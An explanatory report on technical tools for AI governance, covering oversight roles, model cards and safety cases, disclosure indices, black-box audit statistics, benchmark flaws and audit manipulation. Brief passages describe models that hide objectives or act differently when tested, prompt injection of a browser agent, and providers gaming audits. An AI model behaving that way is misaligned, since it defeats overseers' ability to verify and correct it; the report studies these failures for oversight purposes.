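# Technical tools for AI governance: what audits, verification, documentation, standards and monitoring contribute to human control, and where they fall short

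## What human control of AI needs from computer science

AI governance is the set of processes and institutions through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about artificial intelligence. It includes laws, company policies, contracts, court rulings and technical standards. Much of it depends on facts that only technical work can supply. A regulator who suspects that a hiring program marks down older applicants has to test the program or read its records. A government that wants to limit very large training runs needs a way to measure them. Computer scientists build the tests, records, proofs and devices that produce these facts, and the mechanisms people then use to stop or correct a system.

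### How an AI system gets its behaviour

Conventional software follows rules that a programmer wrote, but most current AI systems learn theirs from data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of this training. A model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. During training, the model processes a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake to make that mistake less likely. The first and largest round, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then fine-tune the model for a purpose by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or by rewarding the outputs that people prefer.

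Developers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window or a filter for harmful content, to make an AI system. Deployment means making that system available, whether to the public, to paying customers or only to the company's own staff. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with much less human supervision than a chatbot, so people have less opportunity to step in before a mistake does harm. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time.

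Nobody writes the rule that a machine-learning system uses to make decisions. The system learns it from data. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Accountable Algorithms* that the source code of such a system therefore shows the learning method but not the decision rule. The rule is in the weights, which are numbers that no one can read as they would read a regulation.

### Who is involved

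Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. The firm that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider, and the employer that runs the tool is a deployer. An employer that commissions a tool and puts it into service under its own name is both.

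The deployer usually has an operator, the person who works with the system day to day. An auditor assesses a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports the result to others. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers over providers and deployers. The people whose applications, loans or medical scans go through the system often have no dealings with any of the others.

### Information, authority and means

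People control an AI system when those responsible for it have the information, authority and practical means to direct, stop or correct it. An engineer who sees a fault but lacks the authority to halt the system can only report it, and a manager with that authority has no reason to use it without some sign of trouble.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an individual overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and choose the action that averts it, self-control, and intentions that fit the job. Someone who can only observe lacks causal power, as does someone whose stop button does not work or whose objections others ignore by default. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build on that work and treat authority as a matter of permissions. They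 also ask whether an intervention is available and workable when someone needs it. They worry that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them any way to do so.

One person rarely has all the knowledge and authority that oversight requires. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hiring system that transcribes recorded video interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100 percent fit. Poor sound causes transcription errors, which get worse when the applicant's first language is not English. The hiring manager gets a warning about sound quality and word errors and can ignore the score for that applicant. A technician monitors fairness measures across all applicants and can switch the scoring off. Compliance officers judge whether a reported problem amounts to unfairness and can also switch the scoring off. The manager, who sees applicants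 one at a time, could ignore many scores without learning that the system scores a whole group too low. Writing out the roles also showed that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other.

Outside the company, authority, information and the ability to act are more often split between different parties. A regulator gets its authority from a statute, but it usually has to ask the company for the facts and then rely on the company to carry out an order. Members of the public can complain, sue or vote, but an applicant who does not know that software scored the application can do little of this.

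For the most advanced models, the shortage of information is severe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers and the public know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most of them, and least about systems that companies use only internally. In a May 2025 talk, *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall cited scores from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers grade what developers disclose. Developers averaged 89% on their models' capabilities, 47% on risks, 31% on mitigations and 15% on impacts. Secrecy may not fully explain the low score for impacts. Bucknall remarked that developers may have little to report because nobody has a good way of assessing impacts.

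### From a rule to its enforcement

A rule takes effect on an AI system through a series of steps, and different people usually carry out each one.

1. A legislature, a regulator or a company sets a requirement, for example that hiring must not discriminate by sex.
2. Someone translates it into a property that one can measure, such as the shares of men and women whom the system recommends for interview.
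3. Someone gathers evidence about that property from tests, records or inspection.
4. A person with authority decides whether the evidence shows a breach.
5. A sanction or a correction follows. The company pays a fine, retrains the model or switches the system off.

The translation in step 2 is harder than it looks. Bucknall describes a "ladder of concreteness" that runs from aims and principles through regulation to technical standards, with each rung requiring more technical expertise. With watermarking, policy moved too quickly towards concrete measures. A watermark is a hidden signal in AI-generated text or images that a detector program can find. Policymakers embraced the idea while it was still unclear whether a watermark could withstand deliberate attempts to remove it, and what it was meant to achieve for text, which anyone can reword.

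Engineers also need information from lawmakers. Suppose a law is meant to cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Engineers can propose several ways of counting that computing power, and each would bring a different number of models under the law. The right choice depends on how many models lawmakers meant to cover, which engineers cannot work out for themselves.

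Current evidence suggests that many countries are better prepared to make rules for AI than to check whether anyone follows them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares countries' readiness across six dimensions, finds the most progress in institutions and organisation. Technical evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability are relatively weaker.

### The idea of technical AI governance

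For years, the standard legal response to automated decisions was to require transparency. In a February 2017 article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, Kroll and colleagues argued that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Few people can read it, and even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do. Full disclosure can also help tax cheats avoid an audit, or reveal private data. Published code also cannot show whether the official rule decided a particular case or a bureaucrat singled the person out.

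Their alternative was to build systems that produce evidence for later review. A system could prove that every decision followed an announced set of rules, applied consistently, without fully revealing those rules. They called this property procedural regularity and showed how to redesign the US State Department's diversity visa lottery to have it. In a companion blog post, *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), they suggested that policymakers borrow the computer scientist's notion of an invariant, a fact about a system that holds whatever the input. Overseers would first decide what they need to know, and designers would then build the system so that overseers can find it out. Procedural regularity does not ensure that the rules themselves are good, since a lottery or a lender can apply a bad rule consistently.

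In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to companies that develop AI. Many of these companies had published ethical principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether they followed them. Brundage and colleagues proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. This is a looser standard than mathematical proof. The proposal draws on institutions (outside audits, rewards for people who report flaws), software (records of how a system was developed and what it did) and hardware (chips with security features, exact measurement of computing power). They did not think such checks would be enough, because some important claims cannot be verified, and governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public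 interest.

The name for the field came into wider use with Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They define technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI, and they see three ways in which it helps:

- It can identify where governance is needed. Someone who follows progress in video generation can better predict the risk from deepfakes.
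- It can inform a choice. Whether a registration scheme or a disclosure duty works better may depend on technical details.
- It can enhance the options available. Better methods for testing a model with black-box access, which is the ability to send inputs and see outputs and nothing more, would let outside auditors check more and so make safety requirements easier to enforce.

They sort the field's open problems into a table. The rows are six capacities, the things people need to be able to do, and the columns are four targets, the parts of AI development and use to which the capacities apply. The table gives an example or two for each combination.

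| Capacity | Data | Compute (chips and computing power) | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment: evaluate systems and their effects | Find illegal or harmful material in training data | Tell AI training from other computing work | Design reliable tests | Measure effects on users and society |
| Access: reach systems and information about them | Let outsiders study datasets without exposing private data | Give researchers computing power | Let outsiders examine models | Let researchers study usage logs |
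| Verification: check claims about systems | Confirm which data went into training | Confirm where a chip is and what it is running | Confirm that a model has a stated property | Make audit results checkable; recognise AI-generated content |
| Security: protect systems from theft and tampering | Stop people extracting training data | Build chips that resist tampering | Prevent theft of the model | Detect attacks on a running system |
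| Operationalisation: turn aims into procedures and standards | *All four targets:* translate policy goals into requirements; correct systems already in use | | | |
| Ecosystem monitoring: follow the field as a whole | *All four targets:* predict developments; map supply chains; assess environmental effects | | | |

Reuel and colleagues do not claim that the six capacities are complete or free of overlap, but others have found the grid useful. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) applies it to AI systems in foreign policy, where it is often impossible to verify in advance how a decision will turn out. The paper recommends that verification there focus on the process.

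Reuel and colleagues also warn against techno-solutionism, the habit of relying on technical fixes for complex problems that often involve judgments about what people should value or permit. Solving every problem in the grid would not solve AI governance. Some of the tools are speculative, and others conflict with each other. Wide access to a model, for example, makes it harder to secure. Hardware that monitors large training runs could also be used to spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate purposes. In hiring, a test can show that a system recommends men more often than women, but not how large a difference the law should tolerate. If the difference comes from decades of unequal promotion reflected in the training data, the remedy may have little to do with the software.

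### An employer's CV-screening system

Take an employer that receives several thousand applications a year and buys software to sort them. The provider trained the model on old applications and the hiring decisions that followed. The system reads each CV, compares it with the job description and produces a score, and recruiters invite people from the top of the list. Hiring is one of the uses that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk, so strict duties fall on provider and deployer alike. Whoever oversees this system would want to know:

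- which applicants and which jobs the training data came from
- whether recommendation rates differ by sex, age or ethnic origin, and whether an update has changed them
- what lowered a particular applicant's score
- how often recruiters depart from the ranking, and whether they look at anyone near the bottom

The overseer would also want to be able to set a score aside, reopen a rejected application, and suspend the system while recruiters continue by hand. The employer normally cannot correct the model by retraining it and has to get the provider to do so, which makes the contract between them part of the control arrangement.

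### A frontier model and its developer's claims

Now take a company about to release a frontier model. It states that the model would give a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon, and that the model pursues no hidden objective of its own. The first statement is already a demanding one. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, multiple developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not exclude that kind of help. The overseer here might be the company's board, a regulator or an outside evaluator, and would want to know:

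- whether the tests brought out everything the model can do
- whether the model that the evaluators tested is the one that customers will use
- whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it
- what the company already does with the model internally

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, explain why some of this is much harder to establish than anything an employer needs to know about a CV screener. Behavioural tests suit claims about bias, robustness or the presence of a capability, because these properties show in a model's outputs. They cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that has one but behaves well during the tests produces the same results as a model without one, however long the run of good results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models have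 become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so this is more than a logical possibility. Seth and Sankarapu also want evidence from inside the model, though they concede that the methods for reading it are not yet mature enough to verify such claims on their own.

An overseer would want to be able to delay an AI model's release, demand further safeguards, restrict who may use the model, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. All of this is feasible while the developer runs the model on its own computers and customers use it over the internet. If the developer publishes the weights for download, it cannot recall them, and users can remove the safeguards and run the model without monitoring.

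## Documentation of datasets, models and systems

An AI system's developers already know much of what an overseer wants to find out, such as where the training data came from, which tests they ran and which uses they intended. Writing this down is the easiest way to pass it on. Until about 2018, machine learning had no usual format for doing so, and a firm could buy a trained model with less documentation than comes with a capacitor.

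### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component, which lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The questions cover the dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance, and are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. For example, if the data is a sample of something larger, the creators have to describe how they checked that it is representative, or explain why it is not. Honest answers about a CV-screening dataset would reveal that the applications came from a handful of employers, and that the label records who got the job rather than who would have done it well.

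Creators should read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change the plan. The other main readers are people deciding whether to use the dataset, often developers who had no part in making it.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a one- or two-page document accompany each trained model. It asks developers to report results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. One sample card describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, which a single overall error rate would not have shown. The intended readers include engineers, buyers and policymakers, as well as the people a model affects, who might use the card to pursue a remedy.

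### A card for the CV-screening system

The card below uses Mitchell and colleagues' nine headings for the employer's CV-screening system. The entries are invented.

| Section | Entry | What a reader can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version 4.2, March 2026. The provider fine-tuned another company's language model. Contact address for faults. | The employer checks that it is running this version. A regulator knows whom to ask. |
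| Intended use | Ranks English-language CVs for office jobs; a recruiter decides. Unsuitable for driving or warehouse jobs and for automatic rejection. | The employer keeps it away from driver recruitment. A regulator can treat automatic rejection as misuse. |
| Factors | Tested by sex and age. Not tested by ethnic origin or disability. | The employer commissions the missing tests or waits for them. |
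| Metrics | Share of each group that the system ranks in the top fifth. | An employer that interviews only the top twentieth asks for new figures. |
| Evaluation data | 12,000 applications to nine British employers, 2023–2024, none of them in the training data. | The employer compares these applicants with its own. |
| Training data | 400,000 applications and the resulting hiring decisions, 2015–2022, mostly in finance. | A hospital looks for another product, or asks for the datasheet. |
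| Quantitative analyses | Men 21%, women 19%. Under 50, 21%; 50 and over, 14%. Women of 50 and over, 11%. | The employer refuses the product or demands a correction. A regulator opens an inquiry. |
| Ethical considerations | Past decisions may reflect discrimination. The software deletes names and photographs before scoring. | The employer asks about other clues to age, such as graduation dates. |
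| Caveats and recommendations | Scores are less reliable for people with long career breaks. Repeat the tests after every update. | Recruiters read those CVs themselves. The employer puts retesting into the contract. |

Someone who looked only at sex would see 21% against 19% and probably miss the 11% for older women. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it had hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were white women, and the factory workers were Black men.

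A model card describes the model, but much depends on how the employer uses it. The provider writes the card before the employer starts using the model, so the card cannot record how often recruiters depart from the ranking or what lowered a particular applicant's score.

### System cards and safety cases

Frontier developers publish much longer documents with their releases, usually called system cards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines these as descriptions of the properties and risk profile of AI systems, and notes that companies use "model card" for much the same thing. The difference between a model and a system matters when a product combines a model with filters, tools and standing instructions, since a change to any of them can change what the product does.

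There is no agreed list of what documentation should contain. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared the documents for five frontier models of 2025. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, including attacks by several outside organisations and assessments of biological risk. Anthropic covered studies of Claude 4.5's internal workings and the risks of the model acting as an agent. Meta emphasised Llama 4's environmental footprint, among other things, and xAI concentrated on what Grok 4.1 refuses to do. Length is also a problem. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, point out that a technical report of more than 50 dense pages may serve AI researchers well but be of little use to anyone else.

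A system card mostly reports results and leaves readers to judge whether they show that the system is safe, whereas a safety case argues this explicitly. A safety case is a structured document, long familiar in nuclear power and railways, that starts from a claim about a system in a particular use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each. Its main reader is whoever has to approve the release.

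Take the frontier developer's claim that its model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. One possible safety case would rest on these claims:

1. In a controlled trial, novices with the model did no better at the relevant tasks than novices with an ordinary search engine.
2. If they did do better, the safeguards block such requests, even from people who try hard to get round them.
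3. Nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the safeguards.

A developer that cannot exclude such help must base its argument on the second and third claims. A critic can then identify the weak point directly. If the attackers in the safeguard test had two days and a real attacker would have months, the second claim lacks support, however good the rest of the document is. But a developer may decide to release first and assemble the argument afterwards, leaving out whatever does not fit.

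### The documents that EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires documentation for high-risk systems such as the CV screener. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the provider must have a technical file before the system goes on the market and must keep it up to date. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, beginning with the system's purpose, provider, version and relation to earlier versions, and how it interacts with other hardware and software. The file must also cover the training data, the development process, the arrangements for human oversight, the test results and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. The file is for the authorities, while the employer gets a shorter set of instructions for use and applicants get neither document.

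Providers of general-purpose models have separate documentation duties to the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises them), to firms that build products on their models, and to the public. Those firms must receive the information listed on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* page, which starts with the tasks the model can perform, the kinds of system it can go into and the acceptable use policy. A voluntary EU code of practice includes a Model Documentation Form, a single template that marks each item for the authorities or for those firms. For the public, providers must publish a summary of the training data on a template from the Commission.

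Under these duties, firms divide the work along the supply chain. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) explains that a firm building on someone else's model does not have to document that model's training data, which it has never seen. It relies on the supplier's summary and documents what it controls, such as the data it used for fine-tuning. The CV-screening provider would therefore describe its 400,000 applications in detail and pass on what its supplier wrote about the underlying language model.

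Passing documents along works better when software can read them. A component inventory, or bill of materials, uses a fixed format to list a product's base model, datasets and software libraries, with the version of each. Engineers already keep such inventories for ordinary software, and two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. If someone finds a serious fault in a base model, a provider can search its inventories for every product that contains that model.

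However, an inventory omits anything that suppliers don't declare. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem of hidden heritage. Developers often train a model on text that another model generated, or on another model's judgments of its answers, and they rarely disclose this in any standard way. A buyer then cannot tell where the model's refusal behavior came from, or what other behavior it acquired in the same way.

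### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a later edition of the index that Bucknall quoted, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the handling of misuse. The mean score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot tell whether a model's results reflect skill or remembered answers.

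The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because the researchers changed the indicators for 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives the same caution about the comparison. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

Scores like these also depend heavily on what the scorers count. In the same month, Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI about 80%, among the best scores of the companies they examined. They gave safety evaluations and critical risks 45% of the weight, and had three language models vote on whether public documents covered each item. Wan and colleagues devoted 34 of their 100 indicators to the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, and 36 to its distribution and use. A company that writes at length about refusals but discloses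 nothing about its data will do well on Mamirov and colleagues' scale and badly on Wan and colleagues' scale.

Developers disclose less about AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 items of information about each of 30 prominent agents, using public sources and correspondence with developers. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Results from the developer's own safety tests were missing for 25 agents, and information about third-party testing was missing for 23. These tests may have been run, but an outsider cannot find out. Four agents had their own system card. Documentation of the underlying model is a poor substitute, since much of an agent's risk comes from the tools, memory and permissions that its developer adds.

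Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, for example, carries out tasks without stopping for approval. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no third-party testing. In 2025, security researchers found that instructions planted in a web page could make it act on an attacker's behalf.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) provides the baseline for models that anyone can download. It examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, as of October 2022. Only 42.8% had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations and 15.4% on evaluation.

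Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a card. Safety-specific fields appeared in 75.2%, and 21.2% referred to an acceptable-use policy. These figures cannot be compared with the earlier study's to show a trend, because that study covered a whole site and this one only its most popular models. Chae and colleagues also relied largely on keywords, which cannot distinguish a careful evaluation from a stock warning.

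### Whether anyone uses the documents

The evidence on whether people use documentation is mostly indirect. Liang and colleagues ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. They compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. For the other 26 models, the cards made no clear difference, possibly because the following weeks included the Thanksgiving holiday. The 29% rise shows only that a fuller page attracts users, not whether they read about the limitations or turned down a model because of them.

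Chae and colleagues conclude that user demand is not driving safety documentation. Among their 500 models, they found practically no relation between downloads and the amount of such documentation, and the developer's identity was a better predictor. *Learning From the Best* (2026) did find sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular model cards, a higher share than in the site-wide figures of 2022.

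Documents can also matter inside the company that writes them. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed forms of documentation and 22 empirical studies. Writing a document should in theory help teams discuss risks and make people think about ethical problems while they can still be fixed, but staff often get neither time nor credit for the work, and the forms fit badly with their daily tools. Employees who notice a problem may also lack the standing to act on it.

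### Unchecked, vague and outdated claims

"Datasheets for Datasets" (Gebru et al.), which introduced datasheets, says that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (Mitchell et al.), which introduced model cards, says that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and recommends outside audits alongside it. Outside reviewers now examine some developers' risk reports, but most cards go online without anyone checking them.

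The usual reply, which has considerable merit, is that someone can be held to account for the claims in a document even if nobody has checked them. Once the CV-screening provider has written that 14% of applicants over 50 reach the top fifth, an auditor can repeat the test and the employer can cite the figure in a contract dispute. Without the card, the provider could say that it never promised anything.

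But the reply holds only for claims that could turn out to be false. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections contain only a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", with no details of which tests the developer ran, what failed or under what conditions. Any test result would be consistent with such a warning, so it doesn't commit the developer to anything.

Written prohibitions can be just as ineffective. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards do not mention it, and the company releases most of the models under a standard open-source licence that permits any use. Chae and colleagues doubt that such a policy binds anyone.

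Accurate claims can also go out of date, even if the model itself doesn't change. Paul and Nandy give the hypothetical example of a card that still reports a 3% rate of false statements after the rate in live use has reached 9%. In another of their hypothetical cases, a company rebuilds the collection of documents that its credit-advice chatbot consults, and the error rate rises from 4% to 9%. Because the weights are the same, the company does not treat the rebuild as a substantial modification that requires a fresh assessment. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with every release, but this would catch neither case, because detecting such changes requires measuring error rates in live use.

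A developer can also rewrite its commitments without announcing it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) studied this in frontier developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies promise to run certain tests and act on the results. The study traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions and compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision. Developers left 64% of the changes unannounced if an announcement must identify the change and its direction, and 30% if any mention of that type of commitment counts. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were less likely to announce these than changes that strengthened one.

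Language models did much of the coding in that study, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. California requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework. Zhu argues that they should also have to list the changes, a remedy that does not depend on the exact percentages. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of one of its frameworks that show every edit.

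### Writing and updating documents automatically

Some of these failures happen because the work is tedious, which makes automation attractive. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes earlier tools, such as the Model Card Toolkit and DocML, that help developers collect information or draft sections while they program. In newer work, language models write the cards, and *MetaGAI* (2026) provides a benchmark for comparing the results.

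Automated documentation works best for figures that software already has. Only 2% of the model cards that Liang and colleagues examined had a section on environmental impact, and 85% of those sections matched a training tool's template, so the tool had apparently written them. Automation is less promising for questions that call for judgment. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because creators benefit mainly from having to think about the answers. A language model that drafts a card from the developer's own files will also tend to leave out whatever the developer never recorded.

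Software needs documents in a common format before it can compare them. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section headings in the cards they studied, including 97 for usage information, and recommend a shared machine-readable format. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) compares Hugging Face cards with a draft documentation standard from September 2025, partly to learn how to keep such a template up to date.

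Paul and Nandy go further by linking the documentation to the running system. Their software applies 43 checks before each release and during operation. For the credit chatbot, it would compute a digital fingerprint of the document collection and compare it with the one from the last assessment. Any difference would trigger a new assessment, even if the weights had not changed. On two company systems, the checks reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit, including three violations serious enough for penalties, with about 75% less labour.

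These checks still don't test whether some documents are accurate. One check confirms that the supplier of the underlying model has published a machine-readable summary of its training data, but a false summary in the right format would pass.

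## Testing a system from the outside

An employer that doubts the figures on a model card can check them by running the system. Black-box access is enough for this, so the developer doesn't have to hand over source code, weights or training data. Journalists and academics can often test systems this way without the developer's help.

### The steps of a black-box audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the CV screener treats men and women alike.

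1. Choose the property to measure, here the share of each sex that the system recommends for interview. Another measure of fairness might give a different verdict on the same answers.
2. Draw the inputs, ideally a random sample of the CVs that the employer receives.
3. Query the system with every CV, keeping the job description and settings the same, and record the version.
4. Score the outputs. A recommendation is a plain yes or no, but free text needs a judge, either a person or another model, and judges make mistakes.
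5. Estimate the property from the scores.
6. Report the uncertainty, meaning the range of true values that could plausibly have produced this sample.

Developers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review of 445 of these benchmarks by 29 experts. Only 16% of the articles that introduced the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

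### The impact ratio of the CV screener

Say the system recommends 100 of 400 men and 36 of 200 women. The selection rates are 25% and 18%, so the impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.18/0.25 = 0.72. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule, the ratio should be at least 0.8. New York City's law on hiring software also relies on impact ratios.

With only 36 women selected, chance could have moved this ratio a long way. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

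√(1/36 − 1/200 + 1/100 − 1/400) ≈ 0.174.

Multiplying and dividing 0.72 by e^(1.96 × 0.174) gives a 95% interval from about 0.51 to 1.01.

The auditor can say that women in this sample did worse than the four-fifths rule allows. If the rule applies to these 600 decisions, that finding may be all the regulator needs. But it doesn't establish how the system will treat future applicants, because the data are compatible with both a system that recommends women at half the rate of men and one that treats them equally. The auditor can call for more testing but cannot conclude that the system is unfair, and has even less basis for concluding that it is fair.

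If the two rates stayed the same, the auditor would need about eleven times as many CVs (from 4,400 men and 2,200 women) to bring the whole interval below 0.8. An employer with one season's applicants doesn't have that many, but an auditor who can send CVs to the system may be able to collect them.

Even a narrow interval would not explain the difference, since the men and women in the sample may have had different experience. To separate the effect of sex from that of experience, an auditor can submit each CV twice, changing only the details that point to the applicant's sex. If the system deletes names before scoring, changing the name would not affect the score, so the auditor would also have to vary subtler clues, such as membership of a women's sports club.

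### When a test finds no failures

The frontier developer's testers make 3,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and the model refuses every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. When no test fails, this upper limit is approximately three divided by the number of tests.

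At a failure rate of 0.1%, a system that handles a million such requests a day would fail on 1,000 of them. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to show that. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the testers would need about three million attempts without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of the real ones, but nobody knows what future attackers will type. Testers therefore often search specifically for failures, which finds more of them but makes the failure rate hard to interpret. Researchers at Anthropic advise caution about the frequencies from one such search, because they aimed it at interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models.

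### Why a result may not carry over to real use

Sampling error is the part of the uncertainty that statistics can handle. A test can have a tiny margin of error and still mislead.

One reason is that test inputs differ from those in real use. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and another 27% relied on it partly. They give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles large ones. Similarly, an auditor who tests the CV screener on finance CVs from a public website learns little about how it ranks nurses.

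A test may also lack what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it measures something other than what its name suggests. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed required answers in a structured format, so a model could fail a reasoning test because it got the format wrong. Of the articles in the review, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Evidence that the benchmark was valid appeared in 53.4% of the articles, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out the newer tests that developers build for themselves.

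Those developers have had trouble too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. In 2024, OpenAI paid engineers to remove faulty problems, with three experts checking each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed. At least 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that reject a correct solution because it gives a function the wrong name. Those flawed problems, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a capable model without inside knowledge might be expected to score no higher than around 84%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

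Some models had already been exposed to the test material. The problems and their solutions are on the public internet, where developers collect training data. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning contained information about a later version of the software.

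OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After another check, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some flaws make scores too low, while others inflate them because weak tests let incomplete solutions pass. A regulator who had set a legal threshold on either benchmark would have had to revise it within months.

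Audit results depend on how the model is prompted and which tools it can use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the phrasing of the user's message substantially changed measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. A model that can search the web or run code may also complete tasks that it fails without those tools. An auditor's result therefore applies only to the configuration tested, which may differ from the one customers use.

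### When the company knows about the audit

All of this depends on the company not changing the system for the audit. Regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance, which gives a company time to prepare.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators searched Meta's public Ad Library for certain keywords and celebrity names to find fraudulent advertisements. Meta tracked those searches, ran them itself and deleted the advertisements that came up. The regulators then saw fewer fraudulent advertisements, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

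A company that answers an auditor's queries directly can cheat by changing only a few answers. In the CV example, the provider could turn a fail into a pass by changing four of its 600 answers, all from rejections of women to recommendations. It would then have recommended 40 of 200 women and 100 of 400 men, a ratio of exactly 0.8, and its real customers would notice no change. Godinot and colleagues use the difference between the two selection rates, which researchers call the demographic parity gap. In an audit of 400 people, half from each group, a company can hide one percentage point of this gap by changing two answers.

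A provider can also tune the system to pass the audit without falsifying any answers. If it knows which CVs the auditor will send, it can train the model to treat those fairly without changing how it treats others.

### The theory of manipulation-proof auditing

How much an auditor can guarantee despite this depends heavily on what the company can do and what the auditor already knows.

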